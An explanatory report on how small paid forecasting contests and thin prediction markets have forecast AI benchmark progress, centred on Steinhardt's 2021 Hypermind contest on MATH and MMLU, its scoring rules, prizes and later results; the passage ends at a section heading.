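# Small-crowd forecasts of AI progress: how reliable thin prediction markets and small paid contests have been

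## How paid contests and prediction markets produce a forecast

Forecasts of AI progress put numbers and dates on what AI systems will be able to do, such as the best score any system will have reached on a mathematics test by next June, or the chance that a company will release a certain model before the end of the year. Since about 2019, funders, researchers and betting platforms have collected such forecasts from small groups of people, usually for modest prizes. Metaculus is a website where people state probabilities without betting. Its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), about a set of competition mathematics problems, drew 60 forecasters, and another, about a reading test called QuALITY, had drawn 11.

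Most of these forecasts come from paid contests or prediction markets. In a contest, each forecaster submits probabilities, and an organiser pays for accuracy once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Both methods combine many opinions into a single forecast that anyone can later check against the outcome.

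### Benchmark questions and how to read the answers

Many of the questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score that lets people compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. A usable question needs a score, a date and written rules for settling it, a step forecasters call resolution.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) has all of these. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of a multi-year research project on crowd prediction. The question is about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes scores on a dashboard, and Good Judgment Open's staff will use the highest score shown there at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December 2026.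 Shortly before the question opened in February, the record was 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Forecasters need to know in advance whose number counts, because two organisations can publish different scores for the same model if they run the test differently. Sites also need a policy on corrections. Unless a question has its own rule, Good Judgment Open settles it using the first figure released and ignores later revisions.

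Forecasters on this question produce a probability distribution by splitting 100% among seven ranges. In its first days, the crowd put 34% on a score between 50% and 55%, 45% on 55% to 65%, 21% on 65% to 75%, and nothing on the other ranges. The median, the point with half the probability on either side, lies near 59% if the probability within each range is spread evenly. A 90% credible interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually with 5% below it and 5% above. On the same assumption, this crowd's interval ran from about 51% to 73%. The tails are the unlikely stretches at either end of a distribution, and this crowd's forecast hardly had any. Ten months ahead, it gave a 0% chance to a score of 75% or more.

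Metaculus forecasters submit a continuous probability curve instead of assigning probabilities to ranges. For one of the dates in its MATH question, Metaculus showed a median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that band. This miss alone is weak evidence, since a result should fall outside the middle half one time in two. Judging calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, takes many questions. For example, about one in ten results should fall outside a 90% interval.

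### How a contest scores and pays

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating exactly what they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. If an organiser instead pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened, they can earn more by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a die. Someone who enters the honest forecast for a six, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while someone who believes 17% but enters 5% earns 0.80.

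The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and began in weather forecasting, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Give 80% to an event that happens and you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it does not happen, you score 0.64. Answering 50% every time gets 0.25 every time. (The same forecasts look worse on Good Judgment Open. As Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) explains, the site adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so its scale runs from 0 to 2, and a yes/no score there is double the one used here.)

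Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove in *Foresight Arena* that the Brier score is proper. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true chance.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes that the chance is 80%, the two rules compare like this:

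| Probability stated | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.170 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.170 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.93 |

Under both the Brier and log rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, though shading a forecast by ten percentage points worsens it only slightly. The rules differ in how they penalize extreme overconfidence. Under the log rule, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if wrong. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity under the log rule, while the worst possible Brier score is finite.

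On a question with a continuous curve, the log score depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual result. A surprising benchmark result lands in the tail, where the curve is low, so the forecaster scores poorly. Metaculus keeps scores finite by adding a thin uniform layer to everyone's curve and limiting how sharply it can peak. The ordinary Brier score gives no credit for a near miss, so for ordered ranges Good Judgment Open uses a variant that does.

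Metaculus tournaments pay forecasters according to their Peer scores. A forecaster's Peer score on a question is the average gap between their log score and everyone else's, times 100, so the Peer scores on any question sum to zero. Metaculus adds up each person's Peer scores, squares the total, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. If three people finish above zero, with totals of 30, 20 and 10, the squares are 900, 400 and 100, and a $500 pool splits into about $321, $143 and $36. For tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize under $50, so the third person's $36 would go to the other two.

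Metaculus calls this arrangement "essentially proper" provided that the tournament has enough independent questions. That is less certain with only a handful, because squaring makes a high total worth disproportionately more, while a very negative total is treated the same as a slightly negative one. A forecaster who is behind therefore has some reason to gamble on extreme answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) raises a broader concern that paying people for beating each other need not make the platform as a whole more accurate. In the extreme case, a forecaster could enter bad forecasts from puppet accounts to look better by comparison. Anyone competing for a fixed pool also has a reason to keep useful information private.

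### How a market price forms

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, without having to state a probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to profit by buying at 60 cents or selling at 90, and trades like these push the price towards what traders believe.

The two largest venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, both run order books, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Kalshi is an exchange that the US derivatives regulator approved in 2020, and Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain. An order book is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the highest offer to buy is 55 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 63, nothing trades until somebody accepts one of those prices or posts a better one. Readers usually take the midpoint, here 59 cents, as the market's probability,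 according to the magazine Asterisk's analysis of both venues (2026).

That midpoint means little if the gap is wide. On 30 January 2012, the offers on Barack Obama's re-election on Intrade, an early exchange, were 53.3% and 53.9%. The same day, the offers on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney were 15.1% and 99.0%. The Palin contract traded in a thin market, which is one with so few traders, or so little money on offer, that small trades move the price and wrong prices can persist.

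Informed people stay out of thin markets partly because they have little to win. If the cheapest offer is 40 contracts at 63 cents, a trader who is sure that the true chance is 80% can expect to make 40 × 17 cents, or $6.80, by buying them. Posting a new offer and waiting is not much better. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that an order in a thin market reveals what the trader knows with little chance of any benefit, so traders stay away because other traders have stayed away. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they have no information about it. Nobody will bet against that person, so the market price never reflects what that person knows.

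The effect of thin trading on accuracy is less clear in practice than in theory. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 each, and Asterisk cites one that gave a surge in German cases a 3% chance a week before the Omicron variant hit. The surge happened, but a single unlikely outcome proves little. Across markets on both platforms from January 2024 to early March 2026, Asterisk found that higher trading volume went with better accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. The link was not statistically significant in shorter markets. Many questions about AI run for months or years, so they probably fall into the longer group.

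Hanson's remedy was to replace the missing counterparty with an algorithm that always quotes a price, an automated market maker. A sponsor funds it and accepts a limited loss in return for the forecast. Polymarket began with an automated market maker too, and moved to an order book later. In the version known as the logarithmic market scoring rule, the algorithm tracks how many shares q_i of each outcome i traders hold, and computes

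C(q) = b ln(sum of exp(q_i/b))

where b is a dollar amount that the sponsor picks. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so prices always add up to $1 and rise smoothly as people buy.

Take a yes/no market with b = $100 and no shares sold. The price of "yes" is 50 cents and C is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who believes the event has an 80% chance buys "yes" until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes 138.63 shares and raises C to 100 × ln 5, or $160.94, so the trader pays the difference, $91.63. If the event happens, the shares pay $138.63, a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $91.63. If the 80% estimate is right, the trader's expected profit is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63, or about $19.

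Both payoffs are changes in the log score multiplied by b. Moving the forecast from 50% to 80% gains b × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5), or $47.00, if the event happens, and the loss if it doesn't is b × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.5). Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes the market as a scoring rule that anyone may take over by paying off the last person who used it. The market therefore gives traders the log score's incentive to report what they believe, but *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that they push the price to exactly what they believe if they do not mind risk and look only at the current trade. Real people do mind risk, and someone who dislikes a one-in-five chance of losing $92 will stop buying before the price reaches 80 cents.

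Nineteen dollars is not much for correcting a thirty-point error. The trader has to find the market, read up on the question and leave $92 tied up until it resolves, perhaps a year later. For anyone who values an hour at $40, half an hour of reading uses up the gain. Correcting a smaller error, by moving the price from 50% to 60% when 60% is right, earns an expected $2. A thin market can therefore keep a wrong price even when somebody knows it is wrong, because the profit from correcting it is worth less than the time it takes.

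The sponsor can raise b, but doing so increases its possible loss. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that if b is too small, tiny trades swing the price, and if it is too large, the price barely moves and the sponsor underwrites a large subsidy. On a yes/no market that opens at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose, and the most traders can gain as a group, is b ln 2, or $69 in the example, however many people trade.

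People also forecast for reasons other than money. Hanson cites play-money markets that predicted the 2000 Oscar winners better than four out of five columnists. How much small stakes hurt accuracy needs to be checked case by case.

### Where a small crowd can go wrong

When a small crowd's forecast turns out badly, the likely causes are few participants, small payouts and restrictive forms for entering predictions. With few participants, the one person who knows something may be missing, and a couple of careless entries can shift the median or the price. Small payouts, such as the roughly $20 per question in one contest on AI benchmarks, may not be enough to get people to research a question for an hour or come back to update an old forecast. A restrictive form can stop people from recording what they believe, for instance by capping how wide a distribution may be.

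None of these would explain an error that nearly every forecaster shared. Averaging cannot remove such an error, and a better form would only record it more accurately. Shared errors are hard to distinguish from the effects of the form when both are present, as they may have been in the contest on AI benchmarks that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened in August 2021. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt acknowledged that Hypermind's form limited the standard deviation on some questions, which could have made the forecasters' credible intervals too narrow.

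## The Hypermind contest on four AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, put six questions about AI to Hypermind's forecasters. Two were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would devote to AI, and Steinhardt's later reviews of the contest don't cover them. The other four each asked for the state of the art on one benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt discussed the early forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, published on the blog Bounded Regret on 18 August 2021. Hypermind kept the contest open until the end of September.

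The four benchmarks were:

- MATH, about 12,000 problems from school mathematics competitions, with free-form answers. The record in August 2021 was 6.9%.
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, scored 44% when the benchmark came out in 2020.
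- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in videos.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of labelling images correctly after someone has altered them to fool the system.

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) quotes the rules for the two language benchmarks. The contest counted the highest score reported by the deadline in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel, even if outsiders had no access to the model. On MATH, a system could write out its working before answering and could train on anything except the test questions. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases.

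Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, paid for the contest, according to *Language models surprised us* (2023), an essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Open Philanthropy's grants database entry, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021), lists a $147,180 contract with Hypermind from March 2021 but does not mention Berkeley. Each of the six questions carried $5,000 in prizes, split over four deadlines. Later deadlines had more prize money, with $3,000 of the $30,000 total for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025.

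Sources differ on how many people took part. Steinhardt put the number at 60 to 70, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, reports finishing 70th of 146 in the 2022 round (*Personal forecasting retrospective*, 2022). Perhaps Steinhardt's number is for a typical question and the larger one covers everyone who forecast on any of them. Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters, a term for generalists with a proven record of high accuracy on earlier questions, but as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could sign up.

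The crowd's forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These looked bold at the time. Steinhardt had expected much less, and doubted that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. Lifland also forecast slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks. The problems are hard for people too, with computer science undergraduates scoring between 40% and 90% on a sample of them.

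There was also a technical reason for caution about MATH, whose creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger. They concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just more scale. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### The June 2022 results

Three of the four benchmarks moved faster than the crowd expected, two of them by enough to leave its 90% credible interval.

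| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Error (result minus forecast) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more of its 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because MATH and MMLU both measure language models and their scores tend to rise together. The number of misses is therefore only moderate evidence against the crowd. The size of the MATH error is much stronger evidence. Forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points in a year and considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual gain was 43 points.

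The crowd was too optimistic on only one benchmark, the adversarial CIFAR-10 robustness test. Steinhardt saw this as a worrying sign that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged, but it is a single data point and the error was small.

The MMLU miss was smaller than the one on MATH but easier to interpret, because the timing on MATH was very odd. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, reported 60.0% on MMLU for its Gopher model on 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed. That score already beat the forecast for the following June. Another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022, three months before the deadline.

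### Minerva and the deadline

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it in a post on Google's research blog dated 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then, the best published score on MATH had been 6.9%, unchanged since August 2021.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*) built the model by further training PaLM, an existing Google model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They took care to keep formulas, which ordinary text cleaning tends to strip out. At test time, they showed the model four worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning step by step. They then had it solve each problem many times, 64 times for the largest version, and took the most common final answer.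 Voting works because wrong solutions scatter over many answers, while there are usually few ways to write the right one.

They ran three sizes of model on MATH, which makes it possible to see where the jump came from:

| Size (parameters) | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

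PaLM's results support the MATH paper's claim about scale. Making the model more than sixty times bigger raised its score by only seven points, and a forecast based on size alone would have been below the crowd's 12.7%. Mathematical training and step-by-step prompting added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva model, with voting, got a score that the forecasters had thought extremely unlikely for any system.

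The forecasters could not have foreseen this in detail, since Lewkowycz and colleagues credit the prompting and voting methods to papers from 2022, after the contest had closed. But they didn't need to know the methods to suspect that some method would be found. Very few groups had tried MATH by 2021, and scores on new language benchmarks had often risen fast once people started working on them. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Lifland later listed two related mistakes: giving too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise, and underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them into the field.

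The contest counted results published by 30 June. Planned Obsolescence dates the Minerva paper to 29 June and Google announced it on the 30th, so it met the deadline by a day at most. Steinhardt heard that the timing was pure coincidence. If the deadline had been a few days earlier, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high. The review of the first year would then have reported that the crowd clearly missed on MMLU and was slightly too optimistic about mathematics.

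Published results understated what models could already do. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran MATH on davinci-002, which OpenAI had already made available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had published that score before, so it could not count in the contest. The crowd's forecast was about six points below davinci-002's score, compared with 38 points below Minerva's.

The accident of the date could largely have excused the forecasters' miss for 2022, but it makes no difference to their forecasts for later years. They had put MATH at 21% for June 2023, and Minerva would have been about a year old by then whatever happened in the last week of June 2022. They had also forecast 52% for June 2025, a level Google nearly reached three years early. Wu (2022), one of the model's creators, made the same comparison in *Minerva*, a discussion thread for users of the proof-checking language Lean,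 listing first among the model's achievements a MATH score "which was predicted to happen in 2025".

Planned Obsolescence describes progress on MATH as "lumpy", and this unevenness explains much of the crowd's error. The record did not change for more than a year, then rose 43 points with one paper. When progress is this uneven, a sensible one-year forecast puts a lot of probability near the old record and has a long tail above it. The crowd's forecast had hardly any tail. The width cap in Hypermind's form may have contributed, although Samotsvety Forecasting, a separate group that worked for Steinhardt without such a cap, also expected slower progress than occurred.

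### The 2023 round

In a review of the first year, Steinhardt argued that machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. Steinhardt acknowledged that there was almost nothing to check this against, because researchers seldom write down their predictions, and asked them to start. On 17 July 2022, after a one-hour session with the research group, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The reasoning behind them is also public.

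For MATH, the group listed improvements that somebody could still make to Minerva, such as a better method than majority voting for picking among answers (easily 8 points, at most 25), more training data (perhaps 5) and better prompting (3 to 5). Assuming that a large company tried, they estimated a total gain of about 21 points, to 71%. They also extended the trend in the record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would have reached 85% by June 2023 at that rate. But progress on benchmarks usually slows after a first big jump, so they cut the rate to 60% of that and got 71% again. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, based on how often laboratories released major language models or mathematics papers.

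Steinhardt's first median was 71%. The Metaculus crowd stood at 74%, and Steinhardt moved to 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

For MMLU, the group noticed that the two best models were good at different things. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, while Chinchilla, the overall record holder, scored 54.9% on them. A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, raising the record from 67.5% to 74.2% using only abilities that existing models already had. The group then allowed for a year of further improvement and reached a median of 82%, close to the Metaculus forecast.

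Hypermind's forecasts were much lower at that point, with medians of 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The MMLU figure was below what the two existing models would score in combination, and Steinhardt said in the post that it seemed too low. Hypermind took forecasts for this round until 14 August 2022, four weeks later, so its forecasters could read Steinhardt's post and the Metaculus numbers before the deadline.

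*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6% and MMLU 86.4%. Steinhardt's median forecasts were 3 points too high on MATH and 4 points too low on MMLU, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The Metaculus crowd of July 2022 did slightly better. On MATH, the result fell within the Hypermind crowd's range, and Steinhardt scored Hypermind's forecast above the other two because its range was narrower. On MMLU, the result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution for the second year running.

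Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), a settled question about MMLU with 36 forecasters, shows a median of 86.6%. That is within a quarter of a point of the result, but it is probably the crowd's last forecast, made after GPT-4's score had become public. Steinhardt was right to use the July 2022 forecasts, because those are the ones that show foresight.

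Hypermind's success on MATH was partly due to the rules. The 69.6% came from a paper by Lightman and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics. In the same paper, a better way of choosing among several answers raised the score by about 10 points. Steinhardt disqualified that version because it was trained on data the rules did not allow. Otherwise, the official result would have been near 80%, which is below Steinhardt's 80th percentile of 84% but about 15 points above Hypermind's July median.

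Steinhardt later reviewed both the numbers and the reasoning, and graded the reasoning "good but not great". Most of the expected improvements had happened in some form. The main omission was that the next model would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

### Ranking five sets of forecasts

Steinhardt then ranked five sets of forecasts. Metaculus and Steinhardt were roughly tied for first. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, came third. The tournament's superforecasters came fourth and Hypermind's forecasters last.

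The evidence for the middle of that order is indirect. Karger and colleagues had asked about 2024 and 2030, so nobody could score their participants' forecasts in August 2023. Steinhardt used the current Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth because it had an extra year of information. That forecast gave MATH a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and MMLU a 50% chance. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four would have been 5% if the participants' forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and Metaculus was right.

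This is a reasonable stopgap, but it uses Metaculus as the standard in a comparison that Metaculus wins. Anyone who agreed with the Metaculus crowd was bound to do well, and Steinhardt had already adjusted his forecasts towards that crowd. He also had a conflict of interest, which he had called "a bit sketchy" a year earlier, because he commissioned the questions, had the final say on how to settle them, forecast them and drew up the ranking.

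This probably changed little, since the one ruling that mattered, on the Lightman paper, helped Hypermind most.

The ranking surprised Steinhardt, who had thought a year earlier that experts were worse at forecasting AI progress than generalist forecasters. Experts who agree to register a forecast are probably better than average, and they may also have taken more care over a formal number with a little money attached than over the hallway remarks behind Steinhardt's earlier impression. The experts' forecasts were weaker in the tails. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, against Steinhardt's 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most novices make such intervals too narrow.

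One reader, who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament, suggested that Hypermind came last because its traders were less informed. Another asked whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that forecasters had never updated. Nobody answered publicly. If half of the forecasts were stale, the crowd would look too pessimistic even if its active members were not.

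The reader who had taken part in both also said they had stayed out of the MMLU question, among others, after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So at least one member of this small crowd knew the answer and rightly kept it out of the forecast. Another reader objected that prediction markets are supposed to reward inside information. The reply was that people who sign confidentiality agreements owe silence to whoever trusted them. This problem is likely to recur with AI benchmarks, because the people with the best information often work at the companies whose results settle the questions.

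Steinhardt cautioned that the whole exercise rests on only two questions. Even those may not count as two separate tests, because GPT-4 set the record on MMLU and a fine-tuned GPT-4 set the record on MATH. A forecaster who correctly guessed how good the next big model would be had a head start on both. There is more evidence for Hypermind's last place than for the rest of the ranking, because its forecasters had already missed both benchmarks in 2022.

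### June 2024 and June 2025

Steinhardt's August 2023 review appears to be the last published scoring of the contest, so the scores for the remaining two deadlines have to come from other sources.

There is no official figure for June 2024. In March 2025 Metaculus displayed 91.1 beside its MATH question, with no label showing the year or whether it was a forecast or a result. It is unlikely to have been a forecast for June 2025, because the record was already higher. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), had settled at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The number is most likely the June 2024 result or the crowd's last forecast of it, and either would put that month's record at around 91%. For MMLU, Google announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so the June 2024 record was at least that.

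Settling MATH for 2024 would also have required deciding whether models could use tools. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether such a score counted. One said the organisers had ruled out calculators in early 2022, because many competition problems become easy for anyone who can check a thousand cases by computer. Another found no such restriction in the text of the Metaculus question.

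The best evidence for June 2025 is OpenAI's *simple-evals* (2025), a public collection of test code and scores that the company stopped updating that July. Its highest scores are for the model o3, with 98.1% on MATH and 93.3% on MMLU. The MATH score is for a subset of 500 problems, so it might not have met the contest's standard exactly, but the difference can only be small on a benchmark this close to its ceiling.

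| Deadline (30 June) | Hypermind forecast for MATH, 2021 | Metaculus forecast for MATH, July 2022 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | (question not yet open) | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | about 91%, never officially settled |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | about 98%, on 500 problems |

The missing entries in the last column hardly affect how the 2021 forecasts should be judged. A record score cannot decrease, so the 69.6% reached in June 2023 was enough to show that the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were far too low. The crowd's 2025 forecast was about 46 percentage points too low.

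The Metaculus crowd did far better, forecasting in July 2022 when Minerva's results were already known. Its median for MMLU was 88% for June 2024, at least 2 points too low, and 93% for June 2025, less than a point from o3's score. Its MATH forecasts were too low by 8 points for 2024 and 10 for 2025. The comparison favors Metaculus a little, because a forecaster who starts from 50% and expects progress has less room to be wrong than one who starts from 7%. Still, none of these four forecasts was clearly too high.

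Metaculus intended its versions of the two questions to resolve exactly as Hypermind's did, so they could have supplied the missing results. It closed both on 29 June 2025. The MATH question was still unresolved in October 2025, two months after its scheduled resolution date, and the MMLU question, which had 47 forecasters, was still unresolved in November.

The original contest had sixteen benchmark forecasts, on four benchmarks at four deadlines each. Steinhardt scored six of them in his reviews, all four for 2022 and the MATH and MMLU forecasts for 2023. The published record has no results for the video and robustness benchmarks after the first year. Nobody appears to have published a list of payouts for any round, including the 2025 round, which carried $12,000 of the $30,000 in prizes.

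## Whether small payouts or the forecast form caused Hypermind's errors

After the first round, Steinhardt considered three possible explanations for the Hypermind crowd's errors. The prizes may have been too small to reward careful work. The form may have forced people to enter narrower distributions than they wanted. Or the contest may have attracted the wrong forecasters for questions about AI. Steinhardt found all three plausible, but thought AI progress had been surprising even after allowing for them.

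The crowd made two kinds of error, so the explanations need separate checks. Its central forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, and its intervals around those forecasts were too narrow. A cap on interval width could have made the intervals too narrow, but it probably did not make the central forecasts too low.

### What the prizes came to

Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. Divided among 60 to 70 participants, that is $71 to $83 each, which Steinhardt rounded to $80. This averages about $20 for each of the four deadlines, but later deadlines paid more, so $20 is a poor estimate for any single question. The 2022 deadline had $3,000 for all six questions. If Hypermind split each year's money evenly among the questions, a 2022 question had $500, or about $8 per person, and a 2025 question had $2,000, or about $30 per person, payable four years later.

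Even these averages overstate the reward for effort, because a quick guess can also earn a share. A typical forecaster who doubled their share of one 2022 question by reading for an hour would have earned about $8 for that hour, a rate that few people who know machine learning well would work for.

But Hypermind's forecasters usually work for less. Its founder, Servan-Schreiber (2026), puts the cash prizes in its regular play-money market at $5,000 a year in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. That market opened in 2014, and Hypermind's (2026) calibration analysis covers 1,141 markets. If the yearly sum has stayed the same, prizes have averaged about $55 per market. Steinhardt's contest paid roughly nine times as much for its lowest-paid questions.

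Servan-Schreiber reports that in Hypermind's regular market, which pays small prizes, events priced at 80% happen very close to 80% of the time, and events priced at 25% about 25% of the time. This is an easier test than the AI contest because the analysis covers every trade, including late ones made when the outcome may have been fairly clear, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters had to commit most of a year ahead. Still, it suggests that small prizes alone don't stop Hypermind's regulars from forecasting ordinary news sensibly.

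### Experiments with real and play money

The best-known direct test of whether real money improves forecasts also involved Hypermind's founder, Servan-Schreiber. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites where people traded on American football games. On TradeSports, they risked their own money. On NewsFutures, which Servan-Schreiber ran, they used play money, and the richest players could bid for a few real prizes worth some hundreds of dollars. The study compared the last price on each site before noon on game day for 208 games in autumn 2003. About 100 people traded on each game at NewsFutures, and each TradeSports contract drew $7,530 in trades on average.

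The two sites were about equally accurate. The average log score was −0.631 on both, and the average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. The authors also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human participants. After 14 weeks, the play-money site ranked 11th and the real-money site 12th. Their statistical test could detect small differences, since it gave 99% confidence that NewsFutures beat the contestants' averaged forecasts, which scored −0.649.

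Servan-Schreiber had a commercial interest in this result, but a co-author, the economist Justin Wolfers, had bet against it. Servan-Schreiber recalls that the stake was a bottle of wine, which Wolfers handed over.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. Play money may weight opinions better, because the only way to get rich in a play-money market is to predict well, whereas a rich trader in a real-money market may have inherited the money. They also warn that football is a special case, because newspapers and bookmakers already study every team and leave traders little to discover.

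Unlike football, MATH had received little attention in 2021, and a good forecast required someone to read the few existing results and think about what a large laboratory might try next. Extra money should help most with this kind of research, so the football result is weak evidence about whether larger prizes would have helped Steinhardt's contest. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport.

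Servan-Schreiber disputes that money matters there either, citing a comparison of forecasts for the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election in 2016 and 2017. Across these four events, Hypermind's play-money prices were on average 16% more accurate than those of PredictIt, a US real-money market with caps on bets, and 17% more accurate than those of Betfair, an unrestricted British one. Four events is a tiny sample, and he picked them as hard cases from years full of political shocks. A market whose prices leaned towards 50% would score well on a list of upsets whether or not its traders knew more.

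These comparisons don't settle the matter for Steinhardt's contest, because they are between people risking their own money and people risking none. Hypermind's AI forecasters could win cash but could not lose any. The football experiment did not address whether $50,000 in prizes would have produced better forecasts than $5,000.

A disease-forecasting project that Hypermind ran for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is closer to the AI contest. Its total prize budget was a few thousand dollars. The university recruited 500 public-health professionals from 88 countries, who joined dozens of Hypermind's best forecasters. By Servan-Schreiber's account, the project's leader told Congress that this crowd typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. Servan-Schreiber gives no accuracy scores and is describing his own product. Still, if his account is right, a small budget was enough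 when many participants already knew the subject.

### Prizes that reward rank

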